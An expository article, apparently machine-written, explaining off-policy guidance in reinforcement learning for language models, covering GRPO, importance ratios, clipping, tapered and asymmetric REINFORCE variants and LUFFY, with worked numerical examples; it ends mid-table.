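# Off-policy guidance in reinforcement learning for language models: outside and redirected samples, and the distribution shift they cause

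## What is on-policy training, and why add outside samples?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by trial and error. The model attempts a task, a checker scores the attempt, and an algorithm changes the model's weights to make well-scored attempts more likely. Developers of large language models usually apply RL after the model has learned to predict text from a huge corpus and to imitate example answers. RL suits mathematics and programming especially well because a computer can check the result. The model usually learns only from its own attempts. Off-policy guidance adds material from elsewhere, such as a teacher's solution, the first half of one, or a hint. Developers use it when the model's own attempts all fail, or when they want behaviour that the model would not show unaided.

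### How an ordinary update works

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far, and the software draws one. The product of these probabilities along a response is the probability of the whole response. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. This distribution is called a policy and written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. A rollout, or attempt, is one complete response sampled during training. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this setting is unusually simple for reinforcement learning: adding a given token to a text always produces the same result, so all the randomness comes from the policy, and trainers can restart from the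 same prompt as often as they like.

The score is often a verifiable reward, which comes from an automatic check. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, lists three kinds of check: comparing the final answer with a known one, running the code the model wrote, and checking a constraint such as the required format. The reward is usually 1 or 0 and arrives only at the end. A check on the final answer does not cover the reasoning, so a lucky guess also scores 1.

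The policy gradient turns scores into a change of weights:

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[A\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is an attempt, and $J$ is the average reward we train the model to increase. The term $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction to move the weights to make $y$ more likely. The advantage $A$ measures how much better the attempt scored than a baseline. The update makes an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

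The subscript under $\mathbb{E}$ means that the average is over attempts produced by $\pi_\theta$. Samples from the policy being updated are on-policy, and samples from any other distribution are off-policy. The distribution that produced a sample is called its behaviour policy. If a trainer puts off-policy samples into the formula unchanged, the result no longer estimates the gradient of $J$.

Experimental evidence also favors fresh samples. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, compared two ways of training a 1.3-billion-parameter model on correct answers. One used answers from the starting model, and the other used answers from the model as it changed during training. The results were close early on, but fresh samples later led to clearly higher scores on both benchmarks. The paper attributes this to the model being trained, which barely differs from the starting model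 at first and then drifts away from it. Most experiments on guidance use open models (ones whose weights anyone can download) of about 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, so their scores are useful for comparing methods but do not show what current models can do.

### GRPO, and a group with no successes

The baseline has to come from somewhere. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm, trains a second network to predict the reward, and that network is typically about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of $G$ attempts at the same prompt and uses their average reward $\bar r$ as the baseline. Attempt $i$, with reward $r_i$, gets the advantage

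$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

and every token in the attempt shares it.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct attempt gets $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each wrong one gets $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx -0.58$. The two pushes of 1.73 towards the successes balance the six pushes of 0.58 away from the failures. Each success counts for more when successes are rarer. If only one of the eight attempts is correct, it gets about +2.65 and each wrong one gets about −0.38.

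GRPO then gives token $t$ of attempt $i$ the credit

$$c_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{mean}_i\big(\operatorname{mean}_t\, c_{i,t}\big)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The inner mean is taken over the tokens in one attempt, and the outer mean is taken over the attempts in the group. The importance ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ under the current policy divided by its probability under the copy that sampled it. It equals 1 at the first update after sampling and moves away from 1 if the trainer makes further updates on the same batch. The clip function keeps the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, raising the probability of a token in a successful attempt by more than 20% does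 not increase the objective further, which limits how far a single batch can move the policy. The last term, with weight $\beta$, penalises distance from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model before RL. This distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

If all eight attempts fail, every reward is 0, so the average and every numerator $r_i - \bar r$ are also 0. The standard deviation is 0 too, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero. All eight advantages are then exactly 0, and so is the whole bracket. The trainer has generated eight attempts, perhaps tens of thousands of tokens each, but the model learns nothing from the rewards in this all-failure group. If the run uses the KL term, that term still acts, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns that on hard prompts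 it can make the policy drift or even unlearn. A group with eight successes also has zero advantages, but the model has little left to learn from that prompt.

### A model cannot learn from successes it never samples

*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the probability that a group of $G$ attempts contains both successes and failures as $1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. For eight attempts, this is about 90% when $p = 0.25$ but under 8% when $p = 0.01$. At $p = 0.01$, a trainer would need 69 attempts for an even chance of seeing at least one success.

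Problems that a model fails on every attempt are common. In *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, failed all 32 attempts on more than half of a widely used set of mathematics problems. Many training recipes discard such problems. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a correlation of −0.86 across training checkpoints between the share of all-failure problems and performance, though a weaker checkpoint would fail more often whatever made it weak.

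The problem may be the baseline rather than the missing successes. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) logged a run on grade-school word problems in which 69% of groups of four answers gave no signal because the answers were all correct or all wrong. They replaced the group average with a fixed reference, so that a success always counts +1 and a failure always −1. With this one-line change, accuracy reached 73.8%, compared with 28.4% for the standard normalised version. But in an all-failure group, the fixed reference only pushes the model away from four wrong answers and doesn't direct it towards a right one.

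Qu and colleagues tried the other obvious remedies on hard problems. They added a bonus for entropy (randomness in the choice of tokens), loosened the upper clip limit, and trained directly for pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. None of these made more hard problems solvable than plain RL did, and the first two made the model's entropy grow uncontrollably. Mixing in easier problems sped up early learning, but performance then leveled off below what training on the hard problems alone achieved. These tests used one small model and were run by researchers arguing for their own guidance method. Still, the results are consistent with how GRPO works, since it can reinforce a correct attempt only after one has been sampled.

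Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Hint-Based RLVR* (RLVR is RL with verifiable rewards), go further and argue that searching harder among a model's own responses can only sharpen what it already does, whereas outside information expands what it can do. Researchers disagree about how far RL is limited to amplifying existing abilities. The case for guidance holds either way, because a solution the model finds once in a million attempts is too rare to appear in a practical training run. The same argument applies to behaviors other than answering correctly. For example, RL cannot reward a model for admitting a mistake if it never admits one during training.

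The use of outside samples predates language models. *Exploring Deep and Recurrent Architectures for Optimal Control* (2013) describes guided policy search, a robot control method that adds good trajectories from a planning algorithm because otherwise every sample might score poorly. The method then weights the samples to correct for their origin. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) used expert demonstrations in robotics, and criticised an earlier method for Atari games because its imitation loss could prevent the learner from surpassing the expert.

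### Where guidance enters

Methods differ in which tokens the outside source writes and in what text the model has before it while it samples.

| Guidance | Who writes the response | What the model samples from |
|---|---|---|
| Complete expert solution | A person or a stronger model | Nothing: it does not sample this response |
| Prefix of a solution | The outside source begins, the model finishes | The prompt plus the opening of a solution |
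| Hint in the prompt | The model | The prompt plus extra advice |
| Teacher text mid-attempt | The model, then the teacher, then usually the model again | The prompt plus its own partial attempt, as edited |
| Altered prompt or prefix for safety training | The model, sometimes after an opening it did not choose | A context designed to bring out or suppress some behaviour |

Adding a complete, correct solution to the group guarantees that it contains at least one success. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such method, LUFFY, which scores expert solutions alongside the model's own attempts. But none of the tokens in an added solution come from the policy.

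When a method supplies a prefix, the model is given the start of a solution and writes the rest. Qu and colleagues place the prefix in the prompt and instruct the model to build on it. Prefix-RFT joins the prefix to the model's continuation and trains on both. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) excludes outside prefixes from the training targets and attributes the instability of other methods to using outside text as a target. Two methods can therefore show the model the same partial solution but shift the training distribution by very different amounts.

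With hints, the model still writes the whole response. *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (2025) samples a group of responses and, if the pass rate is 0%, adds a hint to the prompt and samples again. The same model wrote the hint beforehand with the correct answer in view, and the paper argues that this avoids a distribution shift. That is true of the hint's wording, but the attempts are still off-context, meaning that the model sampled them with one prompt while the aim is to improve it under another, the prompt without the hint. Another risk is that very abstract hints may not help on difficult problems, as *KnowRL* (2026) notes.

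Intervening partway through an attempt preserves whatever was good in it. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues, 2026) describes SPLICE, a system in which a tutor model with a reference solution monitors another model's reasoning, cuts a stalled attempt back to its last useful step, inserts a hint and lets the model resume. The resulting traces were used for supervised fine-tuning (training a model to reproduce given responses token by token), not for RL, but measurements on them show the size of the shift. The base version of the model that wrote the traces assigned a typical probability of about 78% to tokens in unedited traces and about 68% to tokens in traces with inserted hints. Some of that gap must come from the problems, since the hinted ones were those the model had failed to solve on its first try. *VH-GPO* (2026) applies the idea to agents, which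 are models that act in an environment over many steps. When every attempt in a group fails, a teacher takes over from a state that the learner reached.

Safety training uses the same methods for a different purpose, and the altered context may make the task harder instead of easier. Developers may add an instruction that makes some misbehaviour more or less likely during sampling, or start the response with text that goes along with a harmful request, so that the model can earn reward for recovering.

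Published work covers these options unevenly. Of the 93 uses that Zhang and colleagues counted, 38 placed the guidance in the model's input, 23 replaced attempts in the group, 20 turned it into an additional training signal, and 12 had the model continue from a fixed opening. According to *Agent-G²* (2026), hint methods have been tested almost exclusively on mathematical reasoning.

### The shifts that ordinary training already has

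Large training runs are rarely strictly on-policy, even without guidance. One reason is that their samples are often stale, meaning they come from weights that are a few updates old. Some responses run far longer than others, so many teams run sampling and training at the same time to avoid leaving processors idle while the last ones finish. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that training with a lag of two updates and the paper's own correction matched the accuracy of the synchronous run in about 42 hours instead of 105. With a lag of ten updates and a more conventional correction, a model of 7 billion parameters collapsed after a handful of attempts had come to dominate each update.

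Sampler-trainer mismatch is numerical. One program, built for speed, samples the responses, and another computes the gradients. Both load the same weights, but they round numbers and order their sums differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two effects exactly. Let $q$ be the sampler's probability for a token, $p_\theta$ the trainer's, and $p_{\text{old}}$ the probability that the trainer would compute with the sampler's weights. Then

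$$\log p_\theta - \log q = (\log p_\theta - \log p_{\text{old}}) + (\log p_{\text{old}} - \log q)$$

The first bracket is the lag, which grows with every update until the sampler gets new weights. The second is the numerical discrepancy, which stays roughly constant through training.

Both can harm training. Li and colleagues trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model for 40 updates on an arithmetic puzzle. On-policy training raised its score from 8.2% to 46.5%. Without correction, the final score was 26.4% when the sampler ran at reduced numerical precision and 0.2% when the sampler kept its initial weights throughout. *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?* (2026) cites a case in which the small mismatch from a standard sampling program was enough to make RL fail, while training with an exactly matched program proceeded normally.

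Guidance usually involves a much larger gap between the training data and the model's own distribution than a stale sampler does. A stale sampler is the same model from a few updates ago, and the probability it gave each token can be recorded. A human expert's solution may include steps that the model would almost never take, and the probability that the expert would have written them is unknown. Wang, Han and colleagues report in *Don’t Tell the Answer, Truly Guide the Reasoning During RL Rollouts* that training on outside data frequently makes policy updates unstable because the data don't match the model's distribution.

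## How does a sample from another source distort the update?

### Where the policy gradient needs the model's own samples

The average reward on a prompt is a sum over every possible response, each weighted by its probability under the policy:

$$J=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$$

Changing the model's weights changes the probabilities but not the checker's scores. Since $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, the gradient is

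$$\nabla J=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The sum over all possible responses is too large to compute, so the trainer estimates it by averaging over a few samples. This works when the samples come from the policy, because each response then appears in proportion to $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, its weight in the sum. Responses from an outside source appear in proportion to $\mu(y\mid x)$, the source's own distribution, so their average estimates a sum weighted by $\mu$ instead of $\pi_\theta$.

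When samples come from $\mu$, the choice of baseline also affects where training ends up. With the model's own samples, subtracting a constant $b$ from every reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because $\sum_y \pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ is the gradient of the total probability, which is always 1. The terms in this sum no longer cancel when they are weighted by $\mu$ instead of $\pi_\theta$.

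Suppose a model picks the right answer (reward 1) with probability $p = 0.1$ and the wrong one (reward 0) otherwise. Its only parameter is a logit $z$, with $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Raising $z$ increases the log-probability of the right answer at a rate of $1-p = 0.9$ and lowers that of the wrong answer at a rate of $0.1$. The true gradient of the expected reward is therefore $0.1 \times 1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$. If the samples come from a source that is right half the time, the same formula gives $0.5 \times 1 \times 0.9 = 0.45$, five times the true value. Subtracting a baseline of 0.5 from the reward leaves the true gradient at 0.09 but changes the estimate from outside samples to 0.25.

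With two possible answers, the error affects only the size of the step, but with three, training can move the policy toward the wrong answer. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*. (REINFORCE is the basic policy-gradient algorithm; the group-relative version subtracts the group's average reward, as GRPO does.) The answers earn 0, 0.8 and 1, and the source picks them with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, so its average reward is 0.58. Multiplying each answer's advantage by how often the source picks it gives −0.174, 0.132 and 0.042. Because the source rarely picks the best answer, the update favors the answer worth 0.8, and the policy converges on it.

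### Reweighting by the importance ratio

Importance sampling repairs the weights. Multiplying and dividing each term by $\mu(y\mid x)$ turns the gradient into an average over the source's samples:

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\,A(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

In the two-answer case, the ratio is $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$ for the right answer and $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$ for the wrong one. The corrected estimate is $0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.09$, which is the correct value, and it doesn't change with the baseline. On very short responses, outside samples with the right ratios are better data than the model's own samples because they give a less noisy estimate. With no baseline, the variance of a one-sample estimate is 0.0081, against 0.0729 for the model's own samples, because successes occur five times as often and each counts for a fifth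 as much.

The derivation requires $\mu$ to give some probability to every response that the policy might produce and that has a non-zero advantage (the support condition). If the source never produces a response, reweighting by a ratio can't add it to the sum. A source that always produces the same expert solution badly violates this condition.

The opposite mismatch matters more for guidance. Suppose the model would write a certain solution once in a million attempts, while the source writes it half the time. Its ratio is 0.000002, so the solution has almost no effect on the corrected update. This is accurate, since the true gradient is almost flat in that direction, which is why the model was stuck. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, argue that following the true gradient is sometimes undesirable because a good response that is unlikely under the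 model would take very long to learn. Anyone who adds expert solutions to break a run of failures wants them to count for more than their exact ratio allows, and so has to accept some bias.

### Why exact correction fails on long responses

A response's ratio is the product of the ratios of its tokens. If the current policy gives every token 0.99 times the probability that the source gave it, then after 1,000 tokens the ratio is $0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004$. If every token's ratio is 1.01, the product is about 21,000. The weights of these two responses differ by a factor of almost 500 million, even though the policy's probability for each token differs from the source's by only 1%.

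*Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (Cai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calculates the variance for a simple case in which the logarithms of the token ratios are independent and normally distributed with variance $\sigma^2$. The product of the ratios over $t$ tokens then has variance $e^{t\sigma^2}-1$. For $\sigma = 0.1$, a typical deviation of about 10% per token, the variance is 1.7 after 100 tokens and about 22,000 after 1,000. A common rule of thumb estimates the equivalent number of on-policy samples by dividing the number of samples by one plus this variance. By that rule, a batch of 1,024 responses of 1,000 tokens each is equivalent to less than one on-policy response. Real token ratios are not independent, but the paper's training runs also allowed much longer responses, of up to 20,000 tokens.

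So exact correction remains unbiased on long responses but becomes useless, because in almost every batch nearly all the weights are close to zero, and occasionally one response dominates the update. The trainer cannot even compute the ratio for a human expert's text, because the probability of the expert writing it is unknown.

### Correcting one token at a time

GRPO avoids the product by giving each token only its own ratio. This keeps the variance low but corrects only part of the mismatch. Cai and colleagues derive the full correction for token $t$, assuming that the advantage measures the true expected benefit of that token:

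$$\underbrace{\prod_{i=1}^{t-1}\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}{\mu(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}}_{\text{preceding text}}\times\underbrace{\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}}_{\text{this token}}$$

GRPO keeps the last factor and drops the rest, so it adjusts for how likely the policy is to write this token after the preceding text, but not for how likely it is to have produced that text. In reinforcement learning terms, the preceding text is the state, the situation in which a choice is made, so this uncorrected difference is the state-distribution gap.

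An expert proof might open with a substitution the model would almost never try, followed by routine algebra. The substitution is the part the model needs to learn, but its probability ratio is tiny, so it gets little weight in the update. Given the substitution, the model assigns each later token about the same probability as the expert did. Those ratios are all close to 1, so the update trains the model at full strength on a situation it almost never reaches by itself.

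*Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) bounds the gap between the gradient with token ratios and the gradient with their full product. The bound grows in proportion to $e^D - 1$, where $D$ is the sum of the absolute logarithms of the token ratios. With a ratio of 1.01 at each of 1,000 tokens, $D$ is about 10 and the factor is about 21,000, which is too large for the bound to guarantee anything useful. The paper proposes a random test that each token passes with a probability proportional to its ratio. Tokens that pass get a weight of 1, and the others keep their ratios as weights. The tokens that pass follow the current policy's distribution, given the text before them. The paper concludes that the procedure adds no bias, but the tokens that fail are no longer a fair sample of the source. In the two-answer case with no baseline, the procedure gives 0.13 on average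 instead of 0.09.

Some methods use an intermediate weight based on the geometric mean of the token ratios. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) uses one weight for the whole response, the geometric mean of all its token ratios. TAPO, from Cai and colleagues, gives each token the geometric mean of the ratios up to and including that token. Both keep the variance down, but neither is the exact correction. For a 1,000-token response with a ratio of 1.01 at every token, the geometric mean is 1.01, while the exact weight is about 21,000. The geometric mean measures average drift, which the trainer can use to decide when to stop trusting a passage.

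In experiments with an 8-billion-parameter model, TAPO averaged 41.0% on four mathematics competitions, compared with 35.1% for GSPO and 27.7% for GRPO, and both older methods eventually collapsed. Training became highly unstable when TAPO used the raw product instead of the geometric mean. However, a rival method that uses only token ratios reached 40.5%, so the correction for preceding text may explain little of the gain over GRPO. The samples came from copies of the model a few updates old, which differ from the current model much less than a teacher's solution does.

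### What clipping throws away

GRPO clips each token's probability ratio, usually at 0.8 and 1.2. The clip removes a token's gradient only when the policy has already moved far enough in the direction the update would push it, which means the ratio is above 1.2 in a successful attempt or below 0.8 in a failed one.

The two-answer case shows the resulting bias. The source is right half the time and the baseline is 0.5. At $p = 0.1$, the ratios of 0.2 and 1.8 are far outside the clip range, but the clip has no effect because the policy still has to move towards the right answer. The estimate is therefore correct, at 0.09. Further training on the same samples raises $p$. At $p = 0.6$, the ratio is $0.6/0.5 = 1.2$ for the right answer and $0.4/0.5 = 0.8$ for the wrong one. Past this point the clip removes the gradient from both answers, so learning stops at 60% until new samples arrive. The true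 gradient there is $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$, compared with 0.09 at the start.

Le Roux and colleagues trained Meta's open model Llama 3 8B on a fixed set of its own earlier answers to grade-school word problems. PPO, which uses the same clip, made little progress because most of the data soon fell outside the clipping range.

Truncation is gentler than clipping because it caps the weight but keeps the gradient. With a cap of 1, a response with a ratio of 1.8 still counts, with a weight of 1. The estimate is also biased, dropping from 0.09 to 0.07 in the two-answer case with a baseline of 0.5, but no single response can dominate a batch. Clipping and truncation both have the largest effect on the samples furthest from the source, so their bias is systematic and doesn't average out over more data.

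### Failures the model no longer makes

A wrong answer from another source is more dangerous than a right one. For example, the model in the two-answer case might have improved to $p = 0.999$, with successes scored +1 and failures −1. When it trains on its own attempts, failures make up one in a thousand, and their expected push on the logit is about 0.001. If it trains instead on samples from a source that is wrong half the time, without importance ratios, the expected push at each step is about 0.5 from failures and only 0.0005 from successes, so nearly all of the update comes from a mistake the model now rarely makes.

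According to Le Roux and colleagues, this has no natural end because the objective can always improve by making a single failure less likely. Unmodified training on successes maximises $\log\pi_\theta(y)$, which can't exceed 0, but training on failures maximises $-\log\pi_\theta(y)$, which grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. On-policy training avoids this problem because a response with a tiny probability hardly ever appears in the data.

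In the two-answer case this does no harm, since any probability taken from the wrong answer goes to the right one. In a language model, that probability can go to any other output. When Le Roux and colleagues trained without ratios, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. By the end, most outputs were unusable and lacked the phrase that introduces the final answer.

*ASymPO* (2026) describes a related imbalance in groups that mix successes and failures. The upward and downward pushes in a GRPO group should cancel, but each response's share of the loss also depends on its log-probability. If the current model assigns the failures much lower probabilities than the successes, their log-probabilities are larger in absolute value and the pushes no longer cancel. The behaviour policy's probabilities normally provide a common scale, but they are missing for many outside sources.

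### Tapering the failures

Le Roux and colleagues address this with Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR), which weights successes and failures differently. A success gets a weight of 1, as in supervised fine-tuning, and a failure gets its whole-response ratio, capped at 1. At $p = 0.999$ in the two-answer case, a failure's ratio is $0.001/0.5 = 0.002$, which reduces its expected push to the on-policy value of 0.001. The table compares TOPR with the alternatives they discuss.

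| Method | Weight on a success | Weight on a failure | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on successes | 1 | 0 | Stable, but ignores failures |
| Raw outside samples | 1 | 1 | Pushes failures down without limit |
| Exact importance sampling | Ratio | Ratio | Unbiased, with very high variance |
| Truncated importance sampling | Ratio, at most 1 | Ratio, at most 1 | Stable, but slow to learn unlikely successes |
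| TOPR | 1 | Ratio, at most 1 | Learns unlikely successes quickly and lets failures fade |

They prove that TOPR's objective has an upper limit, and that it would lose this limit if failures kept any minimum weight, however small.

The experiments used 16 answers to each of 7,473 word problems, all sampled from Llama 3 8B before training. Training used no KL penalty. TOPR kept improving, while raw training collapsed and PPO stalled. It also beat training on the successes alone, so the failures were useful for training. On harder competition problems, TOPR almost doubled the base model's accuracy.

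Exact importance sampling did surprisingly well, matching TOPR when the size of each gradient step had a standard limit and failures made up about a third of the data. But after training with a looser limit and 60% failures, the exactly weighted model produced bad solutions 31% of the time, compared with 12% for the base model. TOPR also did worse under these settings, but still improved on the base model. The training answers were at most 512 tokens long and were generated by the base model, conditions that favor exact weighting.

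TOPR needs the probability that the source assigned to each failed sample, but not to successful ones. It therefore suits a set of correct expert solutions, which would all get a weight of 1. But the researchers never tested it on text from a different model, and they expect that doing so would cause numerical difficulties.

### Lowering the baseline

*Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, 2025) introduces AsymRE, which uses no ratios and changes only the baseline $V$ in the advantage $r - V$. Lowering the baseline makes the advantage of successes more positive and brings the negative advantage of failures closer to zero. If rewards are 0 and 1, $V = 0$ amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the successes, and with $V = 1$ the model learns only from failures.

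For a policy that is just a table of probabilities, where training ends depends on how the baseline $V$ compares with the source's average reward, $V^\mu$. If $V$ is below $V^\mu$, the final policy earns at least as much as the source on average and typically keeps a range of responses. That range shrinks as $V$ rises. When $V$ reaches $V^\mu$, the policy generally keeps only the response with the largest value of $\mu(y)(r(y)-V)$.

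The paper's formula explains the three-answer example, in which a baseline of 0.58, exactly the source's average, led training to the answer worth 0.8. With a baseline of 0, the final policy gives that answer a probability of about 0.83 and the best answer 0.17, up from 0.1. If the trainer then samples from this policy and repeats the process, the odds of the best answer improve by a quarter each time, and it becomes the most likely answer in the ninth round. With a baseline between 0.4 and 0.58, however, the best answer still disappears in the first round. The paper describes the choice of baseline as a trade-off, because a very low one slows learning and one that is too high makes the policy settle too early.

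Arnal and colleagues tested the idea on language models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, trained on high-school mathematics problems with rewards of +1 and −1. A copy of the model, refreshed every 250 updates, wrote the samples. With the group average as the baseline, all seven runs of the 8-billion-parameter model collapsed. Lowering the baseline by 0.1 made training stable. They recommend a shift of about that size but add that larger experiments are needed.

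Results were more mixed in a later comparison in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026). AsymRE averaged 48.4% over seven benchmarks and GRPO 46.4%. AsymRE gained most on MATH500, where it scored 79.2% against GRPO's 70.2%, but it did worse than GRPO on three sets of contest problems, AMC23, AIME24 and AIME25. On AIME25, AsymRE scored 14.2% and GRPO 18.5%.

AsymRE gives failures less weight, which seems to conflict with the results for TOPR. Le Roux and colleagues got their best TOPR results when successes made up only 10–20% of the effective weight, and accuracy fell markedly when they made up more than 50%. TOPR's ratios probably explain the difference. They reduce a failure's weight as the model stops producing it, so a large share of failures is safe. AsymRE has no such ratios and is protected only by a lower baseline, but it works when the source's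 probabilities are unknown.

### Does group-relative training need on-policy data at all?

Yao and colleagues think the usual account gives too much importance to who wrote the samples. They derive the group-relative update without any assumption about the source. Start with the goal of raising reward while staying close to the current policy $\pi_t$, with a KL penalty of strength $\tau$. The best policy $\pi$ for this goal satisfies, for any two responses,

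$$r_1-\tau\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_t(y_1\mid x)}=r_2-\tau\log\frac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_t(y_2\mid x)}$$

The equation holds for every pair of responses, whether they come from the model, a teacher or an old log file. A trainer can therefore take any group of responses, measure how far each pair is from satisfying the equation, and reduce the squared error. At the first step $\pi = \pi_t$, so both logarithms are zero and the gradient is, up to a constant, the ordinary group-relative update, $(r_i-\bar r)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$ averaged over the group.

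On this view, the importance ratios in GRPO hardly matter, and clipping works because it limits how far the policy moves. The experiments support this. On word problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing the ratios but keeping the clip made almost no difference, but removing both led to collapse. Widening the clip from 0.8–1.2 to 0.4–3.0 sped up learning without instability, except when the model trained only on samples from its initial version. The same reasoning justifies dropping some failures or giving successes extra weight, which would bias an ordinary policy gradient.

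The derivation shows that a single step makes sense for any data, but not that many such steps lead to the best policy. Yao and colleagues offer no guarantee of convergence, and in their own three-answer example, repeated steps lead to the wrong answer. All of their data came from older versions of the policy, and they leave expert demonstrations to future work. With a source that close, token ratios stay near 1, so it's unsurprising that removing the ratios changed little.

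### When ratios, KL penalties and baselines suffice

*Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) sets out which off-policy updates meet a minimal requirement that the expected update be zero when the policy is already optimal. An update that fails this requirement would, on average, move an optimal policy away from the optimum. The requirement is weaker than unbiasedness, since an update can meet it and still be wrong for every other policy.

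Some updates give each response a single weight and subtract a baseline that depends only on the prompt. Without a KL penalty, such an update can pass the test only if its weights at the optimum are proportional to the whole-response ratio, which has high variance. With a KL penalty, it can also pass without ratios if the trainer subtracts the penalty from each response's reward and uses the average of the results as the baseline.

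The two-answer case shows why this works. Let the reference model be the initial one, with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9, and set the penalty's strength $\beta$ to 0.5. The best policy under the penalty picks the right answer with probability 0.45. Its penalised rewards are

$$1-0.5\ln\frac{0.451}{0.1}\approx 0.247 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0-0.5\ln\frac{0.549}{0.9}\approx 0.247$$

Right and wrong answers both have a value of 0.247, so every advantage is zero and the update is zero regardless of who supplied the samples. But this changes the goal, since the model ends up right only 45% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, it would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

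This also shows what is missing from Yao and colleagues' derivation. They measure the penalty from the current policy, where it is always zero, so no penalty accumulates over many steps on the same data to limit how far the policy moves. Cao and colleagues measure it from a fixed reference. If the source in the three-answer example also serves as the reference, the best policy under the penalty favours the answer worth 1 whenever $\beta$ is below about 0.11.

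Practice often departs from these conditions. GRPO normally adds its KL penalty as a separate term rather than including it in the advantage, and Cai and colleagues and Yao and colleagues both omitted the penalty from their GRPO runs. The theorem does not cover updates that use GRPO's token ratios, so it neither supports nor rules them out. It also requires that the same action in the same state always lead to the same next state, which is true of writing text but not of an agent whose tools return unpredictable results.

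The test does not measure how much data training needs. With the group average as the baseline, Cao and colleagues' guarantee requires samples that cover whatever any candidate policy might write. Lowering the baseline, as AsymRE does, relaxes this requirement. They show that lowering it by $\delta$ is equivalent to adding supervised fine-tuning on the source's responses with weight $\delta$, which keeps the policy close to text in the data. With the KL penalty, the trained policy then does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover, and $\delta$ can shrink as the number of prompts grows. The proofs assume that training finds the exact optimum of its loss, and the paper includes no experiments. The guarantee is weak for a source that writes only one solution to each problem, because it then covers only policies that write that same solution.

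## What happens when a complete expert solution joins the model's own attempts?

Many datasets offer only one worked solution per problem. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced LUFFY for this situation. For each problem, the model makes seven attempts and the trainer adds one solution written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model. All eight responses form one GRPO group, so they share a baseline and enter the same objective. The expert solution joins every group, even those in which the model has already succeeded, as *From Off-Policy to On-Policy* (2026) notes when describing its own version of LUFFY for agents that operate graphical interfaces.

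### One group and one baseline

LUFFY doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so each solution's advantage is its reward minus the group average. The expert solution always has a reward of 1, because Yan and colleagues discarded R1 solutions that failed an automatic check. If $k$ of the model's seven attempts succeed, the group average is $(1+k)/8$.

| The model's successes | Group average | Expert's advantage | Each success by the model | Each failure by the model |
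|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 7 | 1/8 | +7/8 | – | −1/8 |
| 1 of 7 | 2/8 | +6/8 | +6/8 | −2/8 |
| 4 of 7 | 5/8 | +3/8 | +3/8 | −5/8 |
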